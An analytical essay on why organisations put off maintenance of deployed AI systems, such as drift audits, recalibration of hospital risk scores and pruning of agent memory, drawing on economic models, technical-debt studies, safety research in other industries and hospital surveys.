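Suppose the hospital company is 24 months from replacing its system, and recalibration would cost $60,000 and save $120,000. A manager who pays for it from a departmental budget and expects to change jobs in eight months will see only $40,000 of the savings. That manager leaves it to a successor, who faces the same tradeoff. After three such managers, the company has lost $120,000, although each decision was reasonable from the manager's own position.

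Firms know this and can design jobs to avoid it. Besides flat wages, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the first cannot distract the second. In *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011), firms narrow jobs to stop workers from favouring the tasks that pay well, but have less need to when workers hold themselves to moral standards. Staff who care may be the most underrated check on this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the effort people make without a bonus hardly matters in a model with one task, but can matter a great deal when there are several. For example, a data scientist who worries about patients may recalibrate the score without being offered a reward.

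Separate maintenance teams have a weakness too, because whoever sets their budget can't easily measure what they produce. According to Allman, many companies hand finished software to second-tier engineers who earn less than the original developers and often have harder jobs.

If how firms pay staff is the cause of the delay, maintenance should fall after a firm introduces bonuses for launches, and fall less where it is somebody's whole job. Deferral should also be more common where managers change posts quickly. Because the firm itself is losing money, senior managers who discover the problem have a reason to correct it, which they would not have if the losses fell on outsiders.

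### Managers who need good results now

Senior managers may be in no hurry to correct it if they too depend on this year's figures. The economist Michael Jensen argued that managers who care about their firm's share price have no reason to be short-sighted, since inflated earnings are unlikely to fool investors for long. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can be short-sighted even if investors are never fooled.

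In his model, investors use current earnings to forecast future ones. A manager can raise this year's earnings by cutting spending that investors can't see, but this causes a larger loss next year. Investors know that managers do this and mark down everyone's earnings accordingly. A manager who refused to cut would face the same markdown with lower earnings and look worse than the rest, so all managers cut even though none of them benefits.

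How far they go depends on three numbers. Let r be the annual return that shareholders require, π the fraction of their own shares that managers will sell at today's price, and α the weight that investors give to current earnings in their forecasts. Managers keep cutting until one more dollar this year would cost the firm

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

dollars next year. If π is zero, this is just 1 + r, and the managers do what is best for the firm's long-run value. With r at 10%, π at 10% and α at 20% (illustrative values), it comes to about $1.47, against $1.10 for a manager with no eye on the share price. A $60,000 recalibration would then have to save about $88,000 the following year to go ahead, when $66,000 ought to be enough.

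Stein expects managers to cut spending that looks like ordinary running costs, such as extra attention to clients, rather than spending on a new factory, which investors can see. Investors can easily mistake the upkeep of an AI system for a running cost.

*Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) cites a survey in which 78% of the managers asked said they gave up some long-term value for smoother earnings. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites another in which firms demanded higher returns from investments than their cost of capital warranted. However, the managers in the first survey could have given up very little, and the accounting research that Rahmandad and colleagues review casts doubt on the view that the damage is large. Firms that meet or beat forecasts often report superior profits, and one study found that cutting research or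 overheads to raise income had a positive effect on later return on assets. Another found the opposite over time for firms that narrowly beat forecasts through manipulation.

If Stein is right, an established listed company that is about to miss an earnings target will cut upkeep, and will do so before it cuts spending on visible equipment. Start-ups should feel less of this pressure, because investors can learn little about their future from their current earnings. He warns that ordinary accounts may never show whether firms behave this way, since managers are least likely to cut the items that accounts show most clearly. For AI upkeep, the dates of a firm's audits and recalibrations would be better evidence than its published spending.

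### Firms that could not pay for a disaster

A firm's size matters when maintenance mainly guards against a rare catastrophe, rather than the modest, regular losses discussed so far. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) starts from the fact that nobody can pay more than they own. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000.

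Suppose a small provider has assets of $2 million. Undetected drift in its system has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and upkeep costing $60,000 a year would halve that chance. The upkeep would prevent an expected $250,000 of harm a year, but it would save the provider only $10,000 a year in expected losses, because the provider can lose at most $2 million. Even if the law makes it liable for all the harm it causes, the provider will skip the upkeep, as will any firm in the same position with assets of less than about $12 million.

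Shavell himself raises the main objection, which is that under a negligence rule a firm is liable only if it failed to take proper care. Doing the upkeep therefore frees the firm from liability altogether instead of just making an accident less likely. The provider then compares $60,000 with 1% of its assets, and any firm with more than about $6 million does the upkeep. The rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and it works only if a court can tell afterwards whether the firm did the upkeep. Insurance helps little if firms can refuse it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay.

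*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a 2001 Texas rule that required oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond what their own assets could cover. If small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage, they should have changed most. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, shows that small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably after the rule, while large drillers' did not change. Better practice explains only part of the drop, because many small drillers also cut production and those with the worst environmental records left the market.

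Large firms that can pay for the disasters they cause don't have this incentive to skimp on maintenance, unless they keep the risky product in a subsidiary with little money. We would therefore expect small, thinly funded AI providers to be the ones that neglect maintenance that prevents rare, very large losses. They should be no worse than big firms at maintenance that prevents small everyday losses, because they have to pay for those. A small provider that neglects both kinds probably has some other problem, such as a shortage of staff.

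### The capability trap

Firms also neglect maintenance that would make them money. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain how well-meaning managers fall into this "capability trap".

Firms start putting off too much maintenance when output falls short of a target and managers press staff to produce more. Staff first give up breaks and work overtime. When they can't add more hours that way, they skip maintenance and training to free up time. Output rises at first because neglected equipment doesn't fail immediately. Later, breakdowns and defects increase, output drops below the target again, and managers press harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance.

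Managers tend to draw the wrong conclusion from the period before skipped maintenance causes failures. Suppose they need six more hours of production per person each week. Staff find two by cutting idle time and take the other four from maintenance and training. Managers see six extra hours and conclude that people had been slacking, which overstates the gain from cutting idle time by a factor of three. Staff have good reason to hide what they skipped, and the equipment may not fail until months or years after the pressure that caused the failure. Firms also promote the people who rescue failing projects, who then promote others like themselves.

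The chemical company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best firms in its industry, yet its plants were in working order 10 to 15% less of the time. Its mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. At plants that joined a programme of planned maintenance, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not join. The plants that joined may have differed in other ways, so the programme may not account for the whole difference. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, a team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the plant from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known about the problem, and how to solve it, for eight years.

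When a firm stops putting off maintenance, its results get worse before they improve. Maintenance costs at Lima rose by 30% in the first six months of its programme. A manager whose job depends on the next quarter's results may not be able to accept such a rise, even for a project with a return as good as the butane one.

The researchers chose these cases, mostly from heavy industry and manufacturing, so we can't infer from them how common the trap is. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, suggests that the trap also operates in public transport, foster care, prisons and health care, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to investigate.

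How well the trap fits AI depends on whether neglect makes more work for the people who would have done the upkeep. A broken pump takes a mechanic away from planned maintenance. A shop's agent that sends parcels to old addresses may do the same, if the staff who deal with the complaints also prune its memory. A risk score that has drifted may produce no complaints. Then no shortfall is visible and the pressure on staff doesn't grow, so upkeep stays low but doesn't keep falling. In a team caught in the trap, hours spent on emergency repairs should rise as hours spent on upkeep fall, and total spending should eventually exceed that of teams that kept up with the work.

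If short-sighted cuts can start a spiral like this, it is odd that the accounting studies find so little damage. Rahmandad and colleagues set out to explain why disaster is only occasional. In their model a firm has a stock of capability, C, which changes in each period by

ae − C/T

where e is the effort spent on building and maintaining capability, a is how productive that effort is, and T is how long capability lasts on average. Revenue depends on this stock and on the effort that goes directly into earning money. When revenue falls short, managers move effort from capability to earning. If they do this only mildly, the firm always recovers. If they do it strongly, there is a threshold of capability below which every attempt to rescue revenue destroys more capability than the firm can rebuild.

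In one simulation, a firm whose managers react strongly suffers a temporary 25% fall in revenue. It cuts investment in capability, survives and returns to normal, and investors would probably praise its discipline. When the fall is 30% instead, the same firm crosses the threshold and collapses. Managers who had survived the smaller fall would have had no warning of this and, if anything, would have learned to cut deeper next time.

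The firms in the model are hypothetical, and real managers might notice the danger and change course in time. But the threshold would explain why most executives admit to short-sighted cuts in surveys, yet accounting studies find that firms making such cuts often do well. Comparing average firms in ordinary years would show almost no harm from deferral, even if it ruins a few. Evidence of the damage would have to come from firms that had already fallen behind on upkeep before a long or severe squeeze.

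## What does the record of software and machine learning show?

Software engineers have written about postponed maintenance for more than thirty years, and engineers at Google extended the subject to machine learning in 2015. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al.) reported that teams could build and launch a model fairly quickly and cheaply, but that keeping it working over the years was difficult and expensive.

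### Why small changes spread

Engineers normally divide a program into parts with clear boundaries so they can change one part without changing the others. A machine-learning model mixes its inputs, which makes such boundaries hard to keep. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a hospital laboratory adopts a new test of kidney function. If staff retrain a patient risk score on the new results, the weights on age and past admissions may change too, so staff have to recheck the whole score.

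A model has an unstable data dependency when it relies on an input that somebody else controls. For example, the risk score might use a frailty estimate from another team's model. If that estimate has always been too high, training will have adjusted the risk score to compensate. When the other team corrects its error, the adjustment remains and the risk score starts to underestimate risk. The hospital can protect itself by keeping a frozen copy of the old frailty model until it has tested the new one, but the copy becomes outdated and somebody has to maintain both versions.

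Undeclared consumers are people or programs that use a model's output without telling the team that runs it. The hospital's bed planners might copy risk scores from a log file and scale them down because they know the scores are too high. If the data team then recalibrates the scores, the planners will prepare too few beds. A fixed cut-off chosen for the old scores may also be wrong for the new ones. The work of recalibration therefore includes finding everyone who depends on the uncorrected scores.

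A model can also influence the data it later learns from, as when nurses' calls prevent the admissions that the score predicted. In a hidden feedback loop, two separate systems influence each other through the outside world. The Google engineers give the example of a web page where one system chooses products and another chooses reviews. An improvement to the first changes what customers click on, which changes the behaviour of the second. The teams may not know that their systems are connected.

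Some of the upkeep they recommend resembles memory pruning. In one of their examples, a company changes its product numbers but keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to its model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model goes wrong because it still relies on them for some products. To find unnecessary inputs, they suggest regularly testing a model with each input left out in turn.

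These problems make faults harder to find and repairs more expensive. But higher repair costs can justify more deferral, so the problems alone do not show that firms maintain their models too little. Sculley and colleagues also argue from experience, and do not count how many systems had these problems, estimate what the repairs cost, or compare machine learning with other software. They acknowledge that technical debt has no strict metric, and warn that a team's speed does not prove that its debt is low.

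### What debt costs its owner

In *Technical Debt and Firm Performance*, Banker, Liang and Ramasubbu (2021) studied technical debt in ordinary business software, using the customer relationship management systems of 26 firms over 11 years. They compared the debt in those systems with each firm's gross profit divided by its total assets at the start of the year. After controlling for other features of the firms and their industries, they estimated that 10% more debt reduces this ratio by 16% on average. With 10% more debt, a firm that makes $50 million of gross profit on $100 million of assets would therefore make about $8 million less a year.

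That effect is surprisingly large for a modest increase in the debt of one system, and its direction is more believable than its size. Shortcuts may cause only part of it, since a badly run firm could both neglect its software and earn less, and a firm with falling profits may cut software maintenance. Statistical controls can remove some of these differences, but 26 firms is a small sample for doing so.

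The damage was smaller in firms with very experienced technology staff, or with a chief information officer among the top managers. Perhaps such firms know which debts they can safely leave. Firms facing faster change and stronger competition accumulated more debt. This could be sensible where launching early is valuable, but we would also expect it from Stein's model of managers under pressure from investors.

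Banker and colleagues also found that the harm to profits grew as systems aged. That strengthens the case for early repair, though a system that will soon be replaced may still not be worth repairing.

Technical debt can also cause outages. In *Technical Debt and the Reliability of Enterprise Software Systems*, Ramasubbu and Kemerer (2016) examined reliability with a competing-risks analysis, a statistical method for events that can happen in more than one way. According to Banker and colleagues, earlier studies of individual systems show that shortcuts make systems less reliable and add to later maintenance. But a risk score can drift without any outage, so these studies provide little evidence about how firms deal with drift.

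### What developers admit in their code

Programmers often leave notes in their code saying that something is unfinished or needs replacing. A typical one reads "TODO: make efficient". Researchers call these notes self-admitted technical debt and use software to find them in projects whose code is public.

In *23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, OBrien, Biswas and colleagues (2022) searched the full history of 2,641 machine-learning projects and found 68,820 comments in which developers admitted to technical debt. Their first detection program, which other researchers had trained on ordinary software, caught 54% of the admissions in a test sample. Adding a search for words such as "todo" and "hacky" raised this to 83%. By January 2021, developers had removed about 27% of the comments.

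Most of the comments had little to do with keeping a deployed system accurate. The researchers classified a sample of 856 by hand. Of those that fitted a standard category of software debt, 41% concerned missing features or code that did not meet requirements such as speed, 26% concerned code that was hard to read, and about 11% concerned testing or monitoring. The researchers also assigned 556 labels for problems specific to machine learning. Of these, 31% were about handling data, and only 2%, or 11 labels, were about prediction quality and reliability.

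*An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) compared 318 machine-learning projects with 318 others, all written in Python. Across 100 random samples of 100,000 code comments from each group, the median share of comments admitting technical debt was 1.9% in machine-learning projects and 0.9% in the others.

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) repeated the analysis with 159 projects of each kind and found a much smaller difference. It also added 159 projects built around large language models.

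| | Language-model projects | Other machine-learning projects | Ordinary projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time before the first admission | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median lifetime of an admission | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Share of admissions that developers later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |

The rate for machine-learning projects is now only 1.27 times that for ordinary projects. The gap narrowed because the rate more than tripled in ordinary projects while it doubled in machine-learning projects, although Selvanayagam and colleagues suggest that machine-learning practice has matured. The team had selected a new set of ordinary projects, so the change may partly reflect that choice.

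Detection errors could account for the remaining difference. When the researchers checked 377 flagged comments from language-model projects by hand, 44% turned out not to be admissions of debt. If the program's error rate was about 32% in ordinary projects, the two groups would have the same true rate. Bhatia and colleagues similarly found that 40% of the comments they checked were false alarms or too vague to classify. The safest conclusion is that admitted debt is common in all kinds of software, and probably somewhat more common in machine learning.

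The figures on removal need even more caution. Selvanayagam and colleagues report that in language-model projects, developers removed only 4.2% of the comments in which they first admitted debt in a file. They conclude that early shortcuts become nearly permanent. But if the overall total includes these first admissions, developers must have removed about 82% of the later ones. A difference this large suggests that the two counts may not be comparable. The paper also gives a median of 1,144 days before debt first appears in a language-model file, but it describes projects started after November 2022 and data collected in early November 2025, less than 1,144 days later.

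A low removal rate would not show that developers were neglecting their work, because, as Fowler pointed out, messy code that nobody needs to change does no harm if left alone. Removing a comment doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem it described, since deleting a whole file deletes its comments too. Comments can also remain after somebody has done the work, and the classification in Selvanayagam and colleagues has a category for these.

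### Newer systems and agents

Developers of language-model software sometimes have to wait for other people before they can fix technical debt. In one comment, a developer promises to remove some code once an outside library is updated. Another comment describes a workaround for Claude 3's lack of an official tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model reads. These teams may be unable to do the work at any reasonable cost, so their delay is weak evidence of neglect.

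Of the comments that Selvanayagam and colleagues assigned to stages of development, 30% belonged to deployment and monitoring, the largest share of any stage. The examples they give are about serving many users quickly and fitting a model into memory, so this share may not reflect a shortage of upkeep. Evaluation accounted for 8%, and alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended, for 4%. Code for these stages may make up less of the project, so the low figures are not evidence that teams evaluate and align their models well.

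Research on the debt of AI agents has just begun. In *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks*, Shany, Sridhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026) plan to compare five frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents that plan and use software tools. The paper is a registered report, which means they published their method before they had results. They intend to count admissions of debt in each framework's code and measure how much electricity the framework uses over 1,500 test runs on three computers. They will use the same language model within each type of task so that differences in energy use come from the frameworks.

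The study will reveal little about safety work, whatever its results. It tests whether untidy frameworks use more energy, and whoever runs the agent pays for most of that energy. Five frameworks are also very few for detecting a relationship. If each framework counts as one data point, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, however many runs the researchers make.

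### Who does the work, and who admits to it

OBrien and colleagues cite earlier research in which most of the technical debt that developers admitted in code comments was fixed by someone other than the comment's author. These developers resemble the manager who leaves recalibration to a successor, although a team may also have good reasons to give the repair to a specialist.

Sculley and colleagues urge teams to reward stability, monitoring and the removal of unneeded inputs as much as gains in accuracy. They probably would not have urged this if teams already did it, but they give no figures on pay or promotion. In their experience, such a culture is most likely to develop where researchers and engineers work on the same team.

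Time pressure also contributes to debt. *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of software built from many small services, which identified tight release dates, work pressure and inexperience as common causes of debt. This fits the capability trap, in which busy staff skip maintenance and later become busier. But pressure can cause debt without starting that cycle, and a list of causes cannot show whether the cycle followed.

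Developers also choose whether to admit debt in a comment, and their choice may depend on who is likely to read it. Never Work in Theory's *Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2023), a summary of research comparing companies with open-source projects, reports that the two were more alike than different. The researchers also suggested that developers may be less willing to admit debt when doing so might affect their careers. If so, a firm that punishes bad news would have fewer comments admitting debt than one that encourages honesty, even if its software was worse.

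Bhatia and colleagues also cite an early study of large open-source projects in which more experienced developers left more admissions of debt. They may get the hardest code to work on or be better at recognising shortcuts. A rise in admitted debt can therefore mean that a team has become more aware of its problems.

### From common debt to neglected safety work

If 10% more debt lowers profits by anything close to 16%, firms have a strong reason to reduce it. Harm to outsiders cannot explain why a firm would fail to prevent its own losses, so these studies do not test whether firms defer more maintenance when the harm falls on others.

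Comments are an especially poor guide to missing audits. A developer can leave a comment next to slow code, but if nobody built a drift audit, there may be no code to comment on. Developers also cannot admit to faults they have not noticed. Simon and colleagues study only the debt from shortcuts that developers took knowingly, not flaws that come to light later. A hospital that never checks its risk score could have clean code even though the score has drifted badly.

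Researchers could learn more by comparing how quickly developers on the same project fix known faults that mostly slow the team down and known faults that mostly harm users. If developers fixed the first kind sooner when the repairs took equal effort, that would suggest that they give less weight to harm to others. OBrien and colleagues assigned only 11 labels for prediction quality and reliability, which is too few for this comparison. Open-source projects may also be unsuitable, because many have no paying customers and no patients whose safety depends on the software.

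## Do firms in other industries cut safety maintenance under financial pressure?

Almost no research isolates how financial pressure affects the maintenance of AI systems, but economists have studied its effect on safety in power stations, gas networks, airlines, mines and hospitals. Most of these studies count accidents or injuries, because firms seldom track what they spend on safety. These counts measure maintenance imperfectly, since they also depend on luck and on how hard a firm works its staff and equipment.

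### When neglect costs the owner money

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profit. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how the number of unsafe events changed over the same years at the sold plants and at the plants the utilities kept. Relative to the utilities' plants, the sold plants had fewer malfunctions that disrupted power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation.

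Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained the plants better because outages cost them more. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a large profit each day the plant is idle. A utility whose prices are set to cover its costs loses less. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that electricity generation at the sold plants rose by 10 percentage points, which fits this explanation.

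The safety gain is doubtful. Unsafe events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected several problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. If profit-seeking owners simply cut maintenance, we would expect safety to get worse, but neither study found that it did. Neither could measure the risk of a meltdown, and Hausman warns that owners have too little reason to prevent one because the law limits their liability.

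Gas utilities have much less to lose from poor maintenance, because US price rules let many of them charge customers for gas that leaks out of the pipes. *Price Regulation and Environmental Externalities* (Hausman and Muehlenbachs, 2016) estimates how much utilities spend to prevent the loss of a thousand cubic feet of gas. Changes in federal pipeline rules affected utilities differently depending on the old pipes they had inherited, which helped the researchers separate the effect of spending from other differences between firms.

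A thousand cubic feet of gas is worth about $5, and letting it escape does about $27 of damage to the climate, plus a small amount from explosions. The utilities spent well under $5 on repairs for each thousand cubic feet saved, so they were leaving leaks that would have cost less to repair than the gas was worth. They were doing too little maintenance even without counting the harm to outsiders, and few studies in any industry show this so directly.

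The same utilities spent $48 to $211 replacing old pipes for every thousand cubic feet of gas saved, generally more than the combined value of the gas and the climate benefits. Regulators usually let utilities earn a return on new pipes but not on repairs, which may explain the contrast. The study's main weakness is that every gas distributor in the data was either price-regulated or government-run, so the researchers could not check whether firms that paid for their own leaks would have repaired more.

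Evidence on liability suggests the same. In *Empirical Analysis of Energy Pipeline Safety*, Walls and Zheng (2021) found significantly fewer serious accidents on Canadian oil and gas pipelines under absolute liability, which makes a firm pay for damage even if it was not at fault. They also found more minor incidents after firms began paying fees for the eventual abandonment of pipelines. The fees may have left less money for upkeep, but other changes in the same period could explain either result.

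### When cash runs short

A firm that would gain from maintenance may still be unable to afford it. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986, by asking whether an airline had more accidents after a less profitable year. The model treats an airline's expected number of accidents as

departures × exp(βm + other factors)

where m is the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. The other factors include the length of flights and the general improvement in safety over time. Rose estimated β at −0.97, so a margin 7.6 percentage points higher goes with about 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

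That estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from some managers being better at both profits and safety. The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the largest. The study has no data on maintenance, so we can't tell whether less profitable airlines skipped inspections, hired less experienced crews or kept older aircraft. Accident risk also did not rise across the industry after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes, despite fears that competition would make flying more dangerous.

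Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used a much larger sample of 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 US firms between 2002 and 2009. They first compared the same workplaces across years. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, its injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher relative to the average. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, so the injuries probably did not cause the debt.

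Debt and injuries could still have a common cause, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three cases in which firms' cash changed for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, the US government temporarily cut the tax on profits that firms brought home from abroad. In 2007 and 2008, the financial crisis hurt firms whose loans happened to be due. Throughout the period, swings in oil prices changed the cash available to oil companies' other businesses. In all three cases, injuries fell when firms had more cash and rose when they had less. The estimates imply that an extra 15 cents of annual cash flow per dollar of assets, a large increase, would reduce injuries by 8 to 12%.

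Each comparison has flaws. The firms that the crisis hit hardest already differed from the others before it, and the oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies. But all three agree, which is more convincing than any one of them alone. As in Rose's study, the results cover training and supervision as well as equipment. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety also worsened after firms broke the terms of their loans and lenders gained more control over them.

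Firms short of cash may be giving up safety work that would pay for itself, much as firms in the capability trap do. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate very roughly that each extra injury reduces a firm's value by $99,000, through higher wages for dangerous work, lost time and lower productivity.

Patients bear more of the harm when a hospital is short of money. *Merchants of death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2022) studied 3,658 US hospitals between 2010 and 2016. From 2012, regulators tested each year whether large banks could survive a recession, and the tested banks then made smaller and more expensive loans to hospitals. The study compared hospitals that borrowed from these banks with those that did not.

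The affected hospitals increased their patient revenue by 5.7%. Each admitted about 367 more patients a year on average, with no more doctors per type of case. On five of six measures, they failed to give the proper treatment 14 to 22% more often than the average rate, for example by not clearing a blocked artery soon enough after a heart attack. The researchers estimate that this led to 859 more deaths from pneumonia a year across all affected hospitals. The effects were larger at hospitals that relied more on bank loans and held less cash, which supports the explanation. But the study measures care, not equipment maintenance, and it assumes that both groups of hospitals would have changed in the same way without the tests.

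Hospitals also show that the effect of a profit-seeking owner varies by industry. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites research finding that harmful events such as falls and infections rose by 25.4% among Medicare patients at hospitals bought by private-equity firms, compared with other hospitals. Unlike a reactor fault, which can shut down the reactor and stop its owner's income for weeks, a patient's fall does not close the hospital.

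### When business is good

Shortage of cash cannot be the whole explanation, because some firms neglect safety when they are doing well. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, followed US metal mines from 1983 to 2015. World markets set metal prices, so price changes alter a mine's income for reasons its managers do not control. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and violations of safety rules by 0.13%. At that rate, a 20% price rise would increase injuries per worker by about 3%.

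High prices give a mine more money for safety equipment, but they also raise the value of the output lost to each hour of training or maintenance. Charles and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at companies that own several mines. When the price rose for the metal at one mine, the company had more cash to spend at its other mines, where an hour of production was worth no more than before. Injuries at those other mines fell. So money improves safety, but at the mine with the rising price, the incentive to produce outweighed this effect and injuries rose. Some of the extra injuries may come from digging in more dangerous ground rather than from neglect, though the rise in violations suggests that managers also took less care.

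Firms may be most tempted to cut safety when they are close to a financial target. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes research by the management scholar Peter Madsen on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their recent performance. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Charles and colleagues cite a study in which listed companies that only just met investors' expectations had more injuries than those that missed them or beat them comfortably.

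This fits Stein's model of short-sighted managers, because a manager who will miss the target anyway gains little by skipping maintenance. It fits less well with the idea that the poorest firms are the most dangerous, though Madsen and Rose studied different periods and measured financial health differently.

### What inspectors and investigators can see

Hausman doubts that nuclear plants would have stayed safe without a regulator able to close them. The threat of closure makes neglect expensive for the owner before anything goes wrong, but only if inspectors can recognise neglect. Cohn and Wardlaw cite an earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe in which firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules, although Cohn and Wardlaw's own results on injuries would suggest the opposite. They note that the earlier study was small and that a firm can make work more dangerous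 without breaking a rule that inspectors check. The number of violations could therefore fall while safety gets worse.

Firms' own reports are no more reliable. A near miss is much easier for an airline to leave unreported than a crash. In Rose's data for 1981 to 1986, airlines reported only 1 to 5% as many incidents on international flights as on comparable domestic ones. Rose suspects that much of the gap is due to underreporting, because the US regulator knew less about what happened abroad. Among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, perhaps because careful airlines report more.

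Investigators can sometimes trace a serious accident to a budget decision. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and the US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs. A manager who knows that investigators could find such a decision has more reason to replace worn parts.

### How AI systems compare

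The reassuring result from nuclear power probably applies to AI outages but not to drift. A provider loses money as soon as its service goes down, as a power company does when a reactor stops, but it still gets paid when its risk score has drifted. Drift also leaves no physical evidence, such as a worn valve, for an investigator to find. If a nurse doesn't phone a patient because the score was too low, and the patient is later admitted to hospital, the patient might have needed admission anyway. Only a comparison across many patients can show that the score was at fault. Inspection of AI systems is also too new for firms to count on inspectors noticing drift.

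AI systems have shorter lives than nuclear plants. A plant can earn money for decades, so its owner gains from keeping it well maintained. Hausman warns that the owner of a plant about to close might skip some repairs, and a firm that replaces its AI model every year or two is often close to retiring the one it has deployed.

A single faulty update can reach every customer of an AI provider at once, while a badly maintained aircraft endangers only the people on or near it. A large provider therefore has a strong reason to test its updates, since it could lose many customers after one visible failure. One repair can also help every customer, which makes upkeep cheap per user. But an airline or a mine has small accidents that can reveal problems before a large one happens, and a provider may get no such warning before an update goes out.

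The hospital's risk score is most like the leaking gas network, because neither the drift nor the leak interrupts service and other people bear most of the harm. Like the gas utilities, a hospital might also skip upkeep and buy an expensive replacement when recalibrating the old score would have been cheaper. A bank's fraud detector is closer to the nuclear plant, because the bank itself loses money when the detector misses fraud.

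The shop with the customer-service agent is most like a metal mine. Stale notes in the agent's memory cost the shop money. But if the same staff handle both pruning and sales, time spent pruning loses the most sales during the busiest weeks of the year, when a stale note can also affect the most customers. We would then expect the shop to neglect pruning more in December than in a slow month, even though it has more cash in December.

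## Do drift audits and recalibration get done?

Nobody counts the drift audits that organisations skip. The nearest evidence comes from practitioners' accounts and surveys of US hospitals. In 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues combined the participants' comments with excerpts from 87 papers.

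Some of the comments match the theory closely. One participant said that providers need customers to want monitoring before they build it, because otherwise customers have no incentive to pay for it, as we would expect where buyers can't see upkeep. Another complained that AI makers and deployers have too little reason to worry about harm to other people. Participants also described competitive pressure to "move fast and break things", even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

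Other comments describe obstacles that could stop even a willing firm from monitoring its systems thoroughly. Participants said thorough monitoring is expensive, though the report gives no figures. They said firms often lack reliable records of correct answers to check a system's output against, and struggle to hire people who can run the checks. They also disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor, who should do it, and who could act on any problems found.

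The report collects views and does not measure how often firms skip monitoring. People who attend a workshop on monitoring are probably more likely than most to notice when it is missing, and may want bigger budgets for it. Their comments show that each of these obstacles exists somewhere, but not which matters most.

### What hospitals report

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed replies from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*.

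Nong's 61% is probably the share of hospitals that tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, so the other 39% likely includes some that tested fewer. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey and its 2024 successor. It reports that 63% of hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy in 2023, and that another 17% had tested some or a few.

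| Check, using the hospital's own data | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | no data | 58% | 79% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they did no monitoring after launch, if the percentages include the 18% that answered "don't know", as the notes to the figures suggest. The respondent was supposed to be whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically its chief information officer. If that person can't say whether anyone monitors the models, regular audits seem unlikely.

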